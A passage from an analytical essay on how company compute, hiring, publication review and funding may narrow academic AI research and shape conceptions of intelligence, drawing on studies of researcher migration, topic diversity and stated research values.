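Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains why. Researchers propose ideas and write the code to test them, but without compute they cannot learn which ideas work. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

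software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research speed scales with compute to the power of 0.45, a laboratory with the same labour as another but a hundredth of the compute would progress at about an eighth of the speed. This formula describes AI companies and its exponent is an assumption, so it gives only a rough idea of a university's position. It also treats all progress as one quantity, although a slower laboratory might find something that a faster one would never try.

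Academics can discover methods that improve small models. They can also train models of several sizes, plot performance against computation and extend the curve to estimate how a method would perform in larger models. These estimates work less well for methods whose advantage appears only at large scale, so academics need a company to run the decisive test. A company has good reason to try an idea that would improve its current models, but much less reason to try one that aims at a different kind of intelligence. The result would resemble industrial selection, with companies choosing among ideas that others had honestly proposed.

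A University of Toronto team trained AlexNet on two graphics cards, which was enough at the time to beat every competitor. More recently, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of OLMo's training data. The result is good evidence that an organisation outside the big companies can make up for a smaller model with skill, although a group with four GPUs could not have trained OLMo.

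Academics are also helped to catch up by the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that it falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly fall of 16-fold to 60-fold, based on the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025. If a company trains a model with 10^25 operations today and the trend holds for three years, matching that model on four A100s at full speed would then take about 14 months at the sixfold rate, 23 days at the 16-fold rate and 10 hours at the 60-fold rate.

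These savings depend on knowing the improved methods, which companies often keep secret. They also come from years of work on one family of models, so most would not apply to a very different learning system. Cheaper training helps academics reproduce an old company model much more than it helps them show that a rival idea works at the current scale.

### Public computing programmes

Governments could buy the compute that universities lack, but public money does not guarantee different ideas. Hao and colleagues found that 85.5% of foundation-model papers whose type of funder they could identify had government support, although companies build most of those models.

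In 2023, a US task force proposed that the government spend $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing power and data. Brookings considers this amount, about $433 million a year, modest compared with what companies spend. If 5,000 research groups shared it equally, each would get about $87,000 a year, enough for more of the small experiments they already run. If ten projects shared it, each would get about $43 million a year. Besiroglu and colleagues put the cost of training widely used models in the tens of millions of dollars, so each project could test one unorthodox idea at a large scale. But frontier training costs may have changed since that estimate, and officials would have to pick ten ideas that had not yet earned high scores.

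When computing power is scarce, researchers may face pressure to pick safer ideas. Canada's national computing platform has been able to meet only 20% of academic demand for GPUs in recent years, according to Brookings. With so little to allocate, reviewers may well prefer projects that are likely to succeed, and these tend to use proven methods.

Public compute easily goes to familiar designs, as two projects show. GENCI, a French public body, supported BigScience, an open research project that trained the language model BLOOM in 2022. BLOOM was far more open than most company models and covered many more languages, but its design was much like OpenAI's GPT-3. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States supplied the supercomputers for ProtT5-XXL, which applied a Google language-model design to proteins. Both projects had scientific value, but neither tested a different conception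 of intelligence.

Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, describes British funding as more "grassroots-based" because the country cannot match big technology companies on cash and compute. The EU has had a similar problem. Brookings puts the EU's planned AI spending for 2021 at $1.2 billion, less than Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone in 2019. Smaller grants could favour ideas that need little compute, but they would not help researchers whose ideas have to be tested at large scale.

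Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities should stop competing at the frontier and concentrate on judging the quality and reliability of research. This would make good use of limited budgets, but it would leave companies to decide which kinds of system exist for universities to judge. Besiroglu and colleagues would instead reserve public compute for work that companies are likely to neglect, including safety research, models for neglected diseases, and risky projects that combine different approaches in search of a new paradigm. Only the risky projects would directly widen the range of ideas about intelligence that researchers can test, because the safety research and disease models could use standard methods.

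Hooker also wants governments to provide long-term funding for unusual hardware, such as chips that imitate neurons or compute with light, because chips based on new materials can take 10 to 20 years to develop. DARPA backed one of the most unusual computers of the 1980s, the Connection Machine, and its maker went bankrupt after the agency's money ran out.

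## Hiring researchers and controlling what they publish

A university that has lost its researchers can do little with extra computing power. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census data on jobs and pay for 42,000 people who publish mainly on AI. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The paper counts any employer outside higher education as industry, including hospitals, and some of these people may no longer do research.

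### From university to company

The share of new AI PhD graduates in North America who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020 (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023). In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) found a smaller change among computer scientists worldwide, across all specialties. They matched 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences with their online career profiles. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of PhD graduates working in academia three years after finishing fell from about 61% to 47%, while the share at six big technology firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%. All these figures predate ChatGPT, so they don't reflect the competition for staff since its release.

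Academics who already have university jobs leave more slowly. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share moving to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s. At 3.4% a year, a department would lose about 29% of its original members in a decade if nobody came back. Roughly 70% of those who leave stay in industry for at least the next few years. Pay is an obvious reason to move. In 2015 dollars, the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.9 million in 2021, while the top 1% in universities earned $301,000 and $392,000.

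Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) found in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* that deep learning specialists and highly cited researchers were more likely than others to leave academia for industry. They used survival analysis, which estimates how a characteristic changes someone's chance of leaving at each point in a career. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a 2025 model, based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry in the following year as ten-year veterans with average citations. That ratio compares two extreme groups, and it may be so high partly because the veterans hardly ever move.

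Miserocchi and colleagues tested whether companies hire these people because of their publications, or whether people who want company jobs happen to publish more. They used data from ICLR, a leading AI conference that makes its referees' scores and rejected papers public. They followed about 18,000 authors who first submitted between 2017 and 2020, and compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar scores and job histories, since acceptance near the borderline is partly luck. Acceptance raised an author's chance of working at one of the six firms by about 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years. Among students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate), the gain reached 9.4 points by the third year. That gain went mainly to men, while women in the same position became more likely to get a permanent-track university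 job instead.

Companies pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor ICLR. Students and postdocs with an accepted paper there were about 1 percentage point more likely to join one of the smaller sponsors within a year. There was no such increase for companies that sponsored the conference only in the year before or after, so meeting recruiters there probably matters a little.

### Does the job change the research?

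If company researchers favour scaling, the company may have hired people who already did (selection), or the job may have changed what they study or believe (treatment). Suppose that 100 university researchers are evenly split between scaling and other approaches, and a company hires 20 of them, 16 of whom favour scaling. Nobody has changed their mind, but 80% of the company's researchers now favour scaling, compared with about 43% (34 of 80) of those still at the university. If the company instead hires ten from each side and converts six of the sceptics, it again has 16 supporters out of 20, but the university remains evenly split and the total number of supporters rises from 50 to 56.

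Selection should therefore make universities more sceptical of the companies' favoured approach, at least until they train or hire new people. In the industrial selection that Holman and Bruner described, by contrast, the sponsor's favourites stay in the scientific community, publish more and train more students.

The ICLR results are good evidence that companies select for published AI research in general, but not that they select for any one view of intelligence. Reviewers at such conferences tend to reward high benchmark scores, so companies that hire accepted authors will get many people who are good at raising scores, whatever they think intelligence is.

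Researchers' own accounts also fit selection. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) draws on interviews with 12 machine learning researchers in universities and companies. Many who had moved to industry said their research had not fundamentally changed. One found that corporate interests steered their work less than the university's constant pressure to publish. But researchers at start-ups said their goals had become much more practical, and one person was returning to a university because their employer had turned to short-term work for clients. The interviewees recruited one another, so they were not a representative sample, and they spoke in 2016, when several big companies gave their laboratories unusual freedom.

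Companies' work can also influence researchers who never join them. One academic told Work that reviewers had begun to object when papers lacked experiments on Atari video games, a test that DeepMind had popularised. The academic thought this unreasonable and said the reviewers had not necessarily worked for DeepMind.

Comparing researchers' papers before and after they change jobs gives more systematic evidence. Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who joined one of the six firms with others who started permanent-track university jobs. Five years after the move, the company group was publishing 46% fewer AI papers and 65% fewer papers in other areas of computer science, relative to the university group. Someone who would otherwise have published two papers of each kind a year would publish about 1.1 on AI and 0.7 on other subjects, raising AI's share of their output from 50% to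 61%.

This looks like treatment, but the company might just have been more willing to approve AI papers for release. Miserocchi and colleagues suspect that AI papers fell overall mostly because companies keep work private. They think papers on language may have fallen least because companies put more effort into a subject where their computers and data give them an advantage. Outside mainstream AI, robotics was among the areas with the largest declines. That could matter for the view that intelligence requires a body, although many robotics papers take no position on it.

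The size of the fall is also uncertain. The researchers who joined companies had been publishing at a rapidly increasing rate before they moved, perhaps because they hoped to be recruited, and some of that extra output might have disappeared anyway. For this reason, Miserocchi and colleagues advise caution about their estimate that the moves reduced the number of public AI papers by about 1,050 a year. Akcigit and colleagues found a similar drop, of about 65% after three years, when they compared academics who left for industry with academics who had followed similar paths but changed universities instead. Those who left also obtained about six times as many patents as they otherwise would have, so they were still doing new work.

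Evidence is mixed on the influence of the papers that researchers publish after joining companies. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that citations rose when researchers joined a company and then declined as they stayed there. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), a later paper by some of the same team, reports that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the six firms became more likely to write AI papers in the most-cited tenth, but less likely to write any cited paper. These findings are compatible if companies release fewer papers and a few of those are cited very often. None of the studies recorded what the researchers thought intelligence was before or after they moved.

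### Joint appointments and the loss of teachers

Some academics work for a company without giving up their university post. Two of Work's interviewees were on loan to industry, and another said that many famous people who seemed to have left were only on leave. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research laboratory used to let established academics keep part-time university appointments, so they could go on teaching and supervising students. Bari, a professor at New York University, says that competition for talent has made such arrangements rarer, but other professors have noticed no change.

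Using payroll records, Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% between 2001 and 2016 to 11.5% between 2017 and 2021. The rate did not change among scientists as a whole. The true figures are probably higher, because the records leave out most consulting.

A joint appointment keeps a teacher at the university, but it may also bring the company's approach into student supervision. A student whose supervisor works part-time at Google DeepMind might get access to better equipment and a route to a job, and would have good reason to choose a topic that suits the equipment and the job. No one seems to have compared these students' thesis topics with their classmates'.

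When professors leave altogether, their students appear to learn less. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, found that after AI professors left universities between 2004 and 2018, students from those universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. After considering other explanations, such as a downturn in the local economy, they concluded that the most likely reason was that the founders knew less about AI. In Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, Gofman adds that departures had no measurable effect on start-ups if the university hired a replacement with similar credentials.

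Start-ups are an indirect measure of teaching, and founding one requires no view about intelligence. Still, the results complicate the idea that hiring spreads the companies' approach. The losses were significant when deep learning professors left, so in those years companies may have reduced how many students learned the method they favoured. Nur Ahmed, who studies industry's role in AI, sees the opposite risk, and told MIT Sloan that if industry's benchmarks win, postdocs will probably follow industry's lead "instead of thinking about things differently". Both could be true, since a student can learn less about deep learning from a professor and still take the leading companies' results as the standard.

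### What companies allow their researchers to publish

Company researchers usually need permission to publish. Internal reviewers check a draft for trade secrets and legal problems, and they may ask for changes or block it. In 2016 this seemed a minor burden. Some industry researchers told Work in interviews that review could delay a paper but not prevent it, and one received a bonus for publishing. Companies published partly to attract staff, and researchers criticised Apple for releasing so little. Publication can also bring prestige. Chesterman and Loy describe universities' unease when Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for research done inside a company.

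Competition has since given companies more reason to keep their research private. In an interview with The Logic, the entrepreneur Richard Socher said that publishing makes sense for a start-up only once it is profitable. In the same article, Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, links reduced sharing to the gap between private models and those outsiders can download. Companies began building language models while they still published freely, and the downloadable ones are now fairly close to the private ones. Companies were sharing less by the time they built models that handle images as well as text, and the private versions of these are well ahead. Secrecy is a plausible cause, though such models may also need data that only companies have.

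In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. Generative AI papers that it considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. Some staff also said the company had become reluctant to publish results that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals. Google replied that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. The company still publishes research, but outsiders can't tell from the published papers which ones it held back.

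### The dispute over "Stochastic Parrots"

The best-known conflict over internal review concerned a paper denying that language models understand language. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and others, including colleagues at Google. They described a language model as a system that strings words together based on how likely they are to co-occur, without reference to meaning. They also warned about the energy that large models consume and the prejudices they absorb from web text. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees.

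Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave Google's account in an email to staff. He wrote that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review one day before the conference deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He thought the paper fell below Google's standard because it ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru then set conditions for staying, including that Google reveal whom it had consulted about the paper, and Google accepted Gebru's resignation.

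Gebru denied having resigned, saying that the email had proposed discussing a leaving date if Google refused the conditions, but that the company had ended the job immediately. Supporters at Google said that people often submitted papers at short notice, and one researcher there said that reviewers had always checked their papers for sensitive information, never for the quality of the literature review. Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a letter of protest. Two months later, Jurowetzki and colleagues also sided with the critics.

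Both sides agree that Google did not want the paper to appear under its name, but they disagree about Google's reasons and about whether Gebru quit. The episode is better evidence that managers could try to stop a paper critical of a technology the company was investing in, whatever their motive, than that Google was defending a conception of intelligence. Dean's stated objections were about energy and bias, not about whether language models understand meaning. The paper came out anyway in March 2021, and "stochastic parrot" became a common phrase among people who doubt that language models think.

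The public learns of disputes mostly when someone leaves angrily, as Gebru did, or when a company dismisses people, as OpenAI did with three safety researchers in October 2026. When a researcher quietly drops a critical paper, or never starts it, there is no public dispute.

### How secrecy distorts counts of papers

Secrecy can make a company's favoured approach look less common than it is. In the earlier example, the company hired 16 supporters of scaling and four other researchers. Suppose that each researcher at the university publishes five papers a year, but secrecy cuts this to two for each researcher at the company. Supporters of scaling would then publish 202 of the 440 papers, or 46%, although they make up half of the researchers, and a study that counted papers would find that scaling was in decline.

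According to Akcigit and colleagues, industry employed 68% of AI researchers in 2019 but produced only about 32% of AI papers. Per person, academics published roughly 4.5 times as many papers as people in industry, though the difference partly reflects people whose jobs no longer involve research.

Reputational review has the opposite effect. If a company blocks papers that criticise large models and approves those that praise them, its published work will suggest more agreement among its staff than there is. Leaving out failed experiments would also make the company's approach look more successful than it is. Someone who reads only the published papers can't tell which of these biases is larger, and the balance could differ between companies.

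The same problem affects studies of researchers who move. A study that identifies employers from the affiliations printed on papers can detect a move only if the person publishes again, so it misses people whose new employer keeps all their work secret. Leaving them out could make the new job seem to change research less than it does. Akcigit and colleagues avoided this by using employment records, which cover people whether or not they publish. But those records list employers and earnings, not what people work on.

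## Whether research topics and stated values have narrowed

If companies' money, computers and jobs favour some approaches to AI, published research should come to cover a narrower range of topics. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) looked for this narrowing on arXiv, a website where researchers post preprints. They took all 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 and measured the thematic diversity of those about AI, meaning how many topics the papers covered, how evenly they were spread across those topics, and how different the topics were from one another.

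### How to measure thematic diversity

Authors label their arXiv preprints by subject, and the four labels that plainly belong to AI cover just under 89,000 papers. To find AI papers under other labels, such as computer vision, Klinger and colleagues listed words that were unusually common under those four, added words that occur in similar contexts, and included any paper whose abstract used enough of them. They had to tune the cut-off by hand. A looser one brought in economics papers, because economists also write about actors and their preferences.

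Klinger and colleagues then used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur in the same abstracts, to sort the vocabulary into 750 topics. One contains "ads", "click" and "revenue", and another "proofs", "theorems" and "conjectures". They discarded 193, mostly stock academic phrases. Each paper is a mixture of the remaining topics, so adding up the mixtures gives each topic's share of the research from a given year or organisation.

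Suppose that a field has only four topics. The concentration index adds up the squares of their shares:

H = Σ p(i)²

where p(i) is topic i's share. If each topic has a quarter of the research, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, the lowest value possible with four topics. If one topic has 70% and the others have 10% each, it rises to 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52. Shannon entropy moves the other way, falling as research becomes more concentrated:

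E = −Σ p(i) ln p(i)

The even split has an entropy of 1.39 and the uneven one 0.94.

Neither formula takes account of what the topics are. Four techniques for recognising objects in photographs would score the same as an even split between photographs, logic, robot bodies and simulated evolution. The Rao-Stirling index therefore multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them, d(i,j), and adds up the results:

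D = Σ d(i,j) p(i) p(j)

Klinger and colleagues treat two topics as close if the same papers often discuss both. The table uses invented distances of 0.2 between similar topics and 0.9 between dissimilar ones, and counts each pair once.

| Shares of the four topics | Concentration index | Entropy | Rao-Stirling, similar topics | Rao-Stirling, dissimilar topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
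| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

By this index, an uneven mixture of dissimilar topics is almost three times as diverse as an even mixture of similar ones.

Klinger and colleagues also used a measure devised by the economist Martin Weitzman. It adds up the distances between topics and ignores each topic's share of papers, so a topic with a handful of papers can count for as much as one with thousands. They calculated three versions each of balance (concentration or entropy), Rao-Stirling diversity and Weitzman diversity, nine measures in all.

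Klinger and colleagues value diversity partly because it lets researchers combine ideas. Yet such combinations can lower measured diversity when distance is defined by which topics appear together. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, combined deep learning with an older technique for searching through possible moves. If many researchers made the same combination, more papers would discuss both techniques, the distance between them would shrink, and the Rao-Stirling index would tend to fall.

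### Did AI research narrow?

Diversity on the balance and Rao-Stirling measures rose strongly after 2012 and stalled from about 2017. Weitzman diversity mostly levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a broader definition of AI, with a different topic model, and with a sample of 1,000 papers from each year. The results were similar, with a slight decline at the end in some versions, so "stalled" describes the findings better than "narrowed".

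Diversity grew fastest just as deep learning took off, perhaps because researchers were trying it on new problems. The 15 most active companies took part in about a quarter of AI papers between 2015 and 2019, and their share was falling by 2020. This timing does not fit the idea that deep learning or company money steadily displaced everything else. Klinger and colleagues accept that companies' share of research had not grown enough to narrow the field directly. They suspect that companies had more influence through joint papers and through citations, because company papers received about twice as many citations as other papers.

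A newer study, *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026), puts the turning point five years earlier. It sorted 494,311 papers from AI journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics. It then measured how unequal the topics' shares were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all topics have equal shares and approaches 1 when one topic out of many has everything. In the example above, the even split scores 0 and the uneven one 0.45. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then rose.

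From 2012 to 2017, one study found AI research becoming more diverse while the other found it becoming more concentrated. The difference may be due to changes in who used arXiv. About 94% of Klinger and colleagues' AI papers date from after 2012, and some of the apparent growth in diversity could have come from new groups of researchers starting to post there. Taking an equal number of papers from each year would not remove that effect. Journals and conferences probably give a steadier picture, which makes 2012 the more plausible turning point. AlexNet's victory came that year, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the growing dominance of deep learning explains the change.

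Their data also show that research can concentrate on a few topics without much company funding. Papers were already unevenly spread across topics in the early 1990s, when hardly any acknowledged a company's support. The most studied topic then was the multilayer perceptron, a forerunner of today's deep networks.

Both datasets end before ChatGPT's release. For the years since, *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracked the most common topics at five large conferences. Large language models were a minor topic until 2023, but by 2025, at the three main machine learning conferences, they had overtaken reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Older subjects such as optimisation fell as a share of papers, but researchers still published many papers on them. Koch and Peterson found the same pattern for the methods that deep learning overtook.

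Measures based on the wording of papers can also mislead. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the vocabulary of papers from before and after 2022. Health and life sciences seemed to have lost diversity, but much of the decline disappeared when the researchers removed 105 boilerplate phrases. Diversity in physics and mathematics hardly changed. The paper describes computer science as coalescing around areas such as deep learning and generative AI, but like the other recent studies, it does not separate company research from university research.

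### Are companies narrower than universities?

Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without, all from after 2015. The samples needed to be the same size because a larger collection usually covers more topics. The company samples were less diverse on all nine measures.

But the samples still differed in how many organisations they came from. A thousand universities, each with a different speciality, would produce a very diverse body of work even if each was narrower than Google. The comparison is good evidence that research involving companies was less diverse as a whole, but weaker evidence that working at a company narrows anyone's research.

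For individual organisations, Klinger and colleagues took the 188 with at least 75 AI papers and used data from 2018, 2019 and 2020 to estimate

diversity = a + b₁ × company + b₂ × log(papers) + b₃ × year

"Company" is 1 for a company and 0 for anything else, so b₁ is the gap in diversity between companies and other organisations that publish the same number of papers. Klinger and colleagues estimated the equation for all nine measures, with and without "organisation fixed effects", which are separate adjustments for each organisation. Of the 18 estimates of b₁, 15 were negative, as one would expect if companies' research were narrower.

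Only five of the 18 estimates are statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires a t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) beyond 1.96 in either direction. The other 13 are too uncertain to mean much. The published table obscures this by putting at least one star, which is supposed to indicate weak significance, beside every estimate of b₁, including one with a t-value of −0.15.

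Three of those five come from the equations with fixed effects, where b₁ has no clear meaning. None of these organisations changed from a university to a company between 2018 and 2020, so the separate adjustment for each one already includes any effect of being a company. Suppose that every university scores 6 for diversity, Google scores 3 and Microsoft scores 5. A company effect of −2 reproduces these scores exactly if the adjustments are −1 for Google and +1 for Microsoft, but so does a company effect of +4 with adjustments of −7 and −5. The data therefore can't be used to tell which company effect is right. Klinger and colleagues remark that the company effect became stronger once they added fixed effects, but the change probably reflects how their software selects among equivalent answers.

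That leaves nine usable estimates. Eight are negative, and two are clearly significant, with t-values of −4.41 and −3.66. One of these uses the version of Rao-Stirling that counts each paper only towards its main topic. The versions that also count secondary topics show no clear gap. Companies' main subjects may be more concentrated than universities', while the other topics in their papers are about as varied. Large companies seem somewhat narrower than universities of similar output, but the size of the gap depends on the measure.

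The year estimates are mostly positive, though few are significant, which hints that individual organisations were becoming more diverse while the field as a whole was not. Klinger and colleagues point out that this can happen if organisations converge on the same topics. For example, if one laboratory studies only vision and another only language, and each then divides its time equally between the two, both become more diverse but the field covers the same topics as before.

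The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, in the same group as Google and Microsoft, although the margins of error are wide. The fixed-effects problem makes it risky to rank universities against companies, but it doesn't affect comparisons between universities, and these four appeared narrower than many less famous ones.

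They are also the four universities that worked with companies most. Companies may have drawn these universities towards corporate interests, or may have chosen partners who already shared them. Competition for places at the same conferences could also narrow the research of both companies and universities. Part of the resemblance is automatic, because a paper by Google and Stanford counts towards both profiles. 60% of company papers had a co-author from an educational institution.

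Papers written jointly by academics and company researchers look more like company research than like other university research. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, studied about 9,250 papers with published code from four areas of AI. Most were written only by academics, and these differed markedly from papers with company authors. Mixed teams leaned towards companies' questions and working practices. If companies are changing what academics study, the change seems to be concentrated among academics who collaborate with them. Following the same academics before and after their first joint paper would help show whether collaboration changed their research.

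No one appears to have repeated the full company comparison on papers from the ChatGPT era. The most similar study from another source is *Understanding Teams and Productivity in Information Retrieval Research (2000-2018)* (2024), which covers the science behind search engines. It also found that academic papers covered more varied topics than company papers, which concentrated on particular platforms, data formats and commercial applications.

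### What companies study

In Klinger and colleagues' data, companies specialised in subjects close to their products and equipment. They devoted a larger share of their papers than other organisations did to advertising revenue, recommendation systems and graphics cards, and also to reinforcement learning and recurrent neural networks, a deep learning method for sequences such as text. Universities and other non-company organisations wrote relatively more about medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics, and swarm optimisation, a method loosely modelled on flocks of birds.

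Two of the specialities provide some evidence that companies don't study only what makes deep learning look good or makes money. Companies were over-represented in work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network, even though this work examines a weakness of their favoured method. They were under-represented in work on autonomous driving, despite its commercial promise. Secrecy might explain that gap.

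Companies gave relatively little attention to arXiv's "artificial intelligence" category, where much of the work on symbolic reasoning appears. Within that category, they focused mainly on reinforcement learning, which uses the same set-up as Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. A shift from logic to reinforcement learning would move research from one conception of intelligence towards another, at least in its methods.

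The evidence on ethics conflicts. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) examined nearly 11,000 papers from three leading conferences and found that company papers did not lag behind academic ones in considering social impact. The sample came only from technical conferences, whereas arXiv also includes university work on law, education and public health. Companies may therefore publish few papers mainly about ethics but raise it in technical papers about as often as academics do.

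Hagendorff and Meding also found that companies published on fashionable topics about two years earlier, on average, than academics did. This affects how to interpret the diversity figures, because if academics follow companies, university research at any given moment will contain more of last year's subjects as well as some of this year's, and will look more diverse. Klinger and colleagues concede that some academic diversity may come from inertia or from a lack of skills and equipment for newer methods. The two-year lead could mean that companies set the agenda or that they notice sooner what works.

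### What influential papers say they value

Researchers can study the same topic for different reasons, which their papers often state. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) examined 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and noted every quality the papers presented as desirable. They started with a list of ethical principles and user rights and added other values as they found them.

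| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight per cent mentioned no societal need, and 98% mentioned no possible harm.

Two members of the team read 40% of the papers independently. They agreed on 87% of decisions about individual sentences, but only moderately on which values a whole paper contained. In an earlier version of the work, included in the doctoral thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021), the percentages for each of the six values above were 9 to 14 points lower. Performance ranked first in both versions, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

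The same caution applies to the figures on companies. The thesis reported that the share of the most cited papers with a company author rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 71% in 2018 and 2019, but the published paper corrected the later figure to 55%. The share with company authors or funding rose from 45% to 79%. Either way, companies became much more prominent over the decade.

The study does not test whether companies brought these values with them, because it does not compare company papers with the rest. It also cannot show that values narrowed, because Birhane and colleagues combined the two periods when they counted values and left comparisons between years to later work. For performance, the published figures allow a rough check. If the two periods contributed about equally, some 60 of the 100 papers had no company author. Only four papers did not value performance, so even if all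 four were among those 60, 93% of the papers without a company author valued it. An emphasis on performance is evidently not unique to companies, which makes sense if benchmark competitions had spread it before companies became a major presence in the field.

Companies' influence seems more likely to appear in how papers discuss efficiency. Birhane and colleagues found that only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency expressed interest in needing few resources. Authors more often presented it as a way to train larger models or use more data, which mainly helps organisations with a lot of compute. Birhane and colleagues argue that the leading values, as researchers currently define them, concentrate power in such organisations. That is an interpretation of how authors use words, though, and university authors may have their own reasons to write about scaling up.

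In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) tracked ten values over time by searching 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for lists of telltale words. Abstracts in AI and related subfields came to mention seven of the ten more often. The range of stated values was therefore not obviously shrinking, although researchers may simply have learned to advertise their work more thoroughly. Birhane and colleagues had warned that automatic methods miss subtly expressed values. Jiang and colleagues plan to examine whether values vary with funding, which would test companies' influence much more directly.

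### How close values come to a conception of intelligence

Stated values are better evidence of how researchers conceive of intelligence than topics such as reinforcement learning, because values show what researchers accept as success. Researchers who value a method because it generalises to many tasks, for example, are using a standard that resembles Legg and Hutter's idea of intelligence as success in a wide range of environments. Birhane and colleagues found that researchers used words such as "progress" and "improvement" as synonyms for higher accuracy. Someone who learns the field from such papers could easily come to think that more accurate systems are more intelligent.

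*Should attention be all we need?* by Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) describes why researchers see the transformer's success as progress toward AGI. The transformer was designed for translation and went on to lead benchmarks in vision and speech as well. Researchers have long regarded success across many tasks as a sign that a method might lead to AGI, and by that reasoning each new task the transformer mastered brought AGI closer. Some also argue that neural networks are on the right path because they resemble brains. Fishman and Hancox-Li reply that researchers have repeatedly chosen what works over what is biologically realistic, and that the transformer had no biological inspiration at all. If they are right, the argument that transformers could lead to AGI rests mostly on how many tasks they perform well.

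The papers in Birhane and colleagues' sample rarely went that far. According to the thesis, they seldom connected performance with human intelligence or cognition. In these papers, "generalisation" often meant only that a model did about as well on test data as on its training data. A network generalises in this sense if it learns from 50,000 photographs and then correctly labels 10,000 similar ones. By Chollet's measure it has shown very little, because the test photographs are so similar to the training ones. Birhane and colleagues also counted learning from less data as "efficiency" together with speed, low cost and saving memory, so the 84% in the table is weak evidence of support for Chollet's view.

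A stated value is also a judgement about what makes research good, not about what intelligence is. Birhane and colleagues take their definition from the philosophy of science, where a value is a property considered desirable in a certain kind of thing. Speed is desirable in an antelope, for example, but it doesn't define one. Similarly, a researcher can say in every paper that they want an accurate model while believing that accuracy has little to do with intelligence. Researchers also write to satisfy reviewers, so their papers may reflect what they expect reviewers to reward more than what they believe.

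## How companies define AGI and how the definitions spread

Researchers rarely state in their papers what they think intelligence is, but several AI companies have published definitions of AGI. OpenAI's definition is the best documented because the company wrote it into a contract with Microsoft and a later lawsuit made parts of the history public.

### From a charter to a contract

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It gives no way to measure this, although one of its promises depends on the definition. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years.

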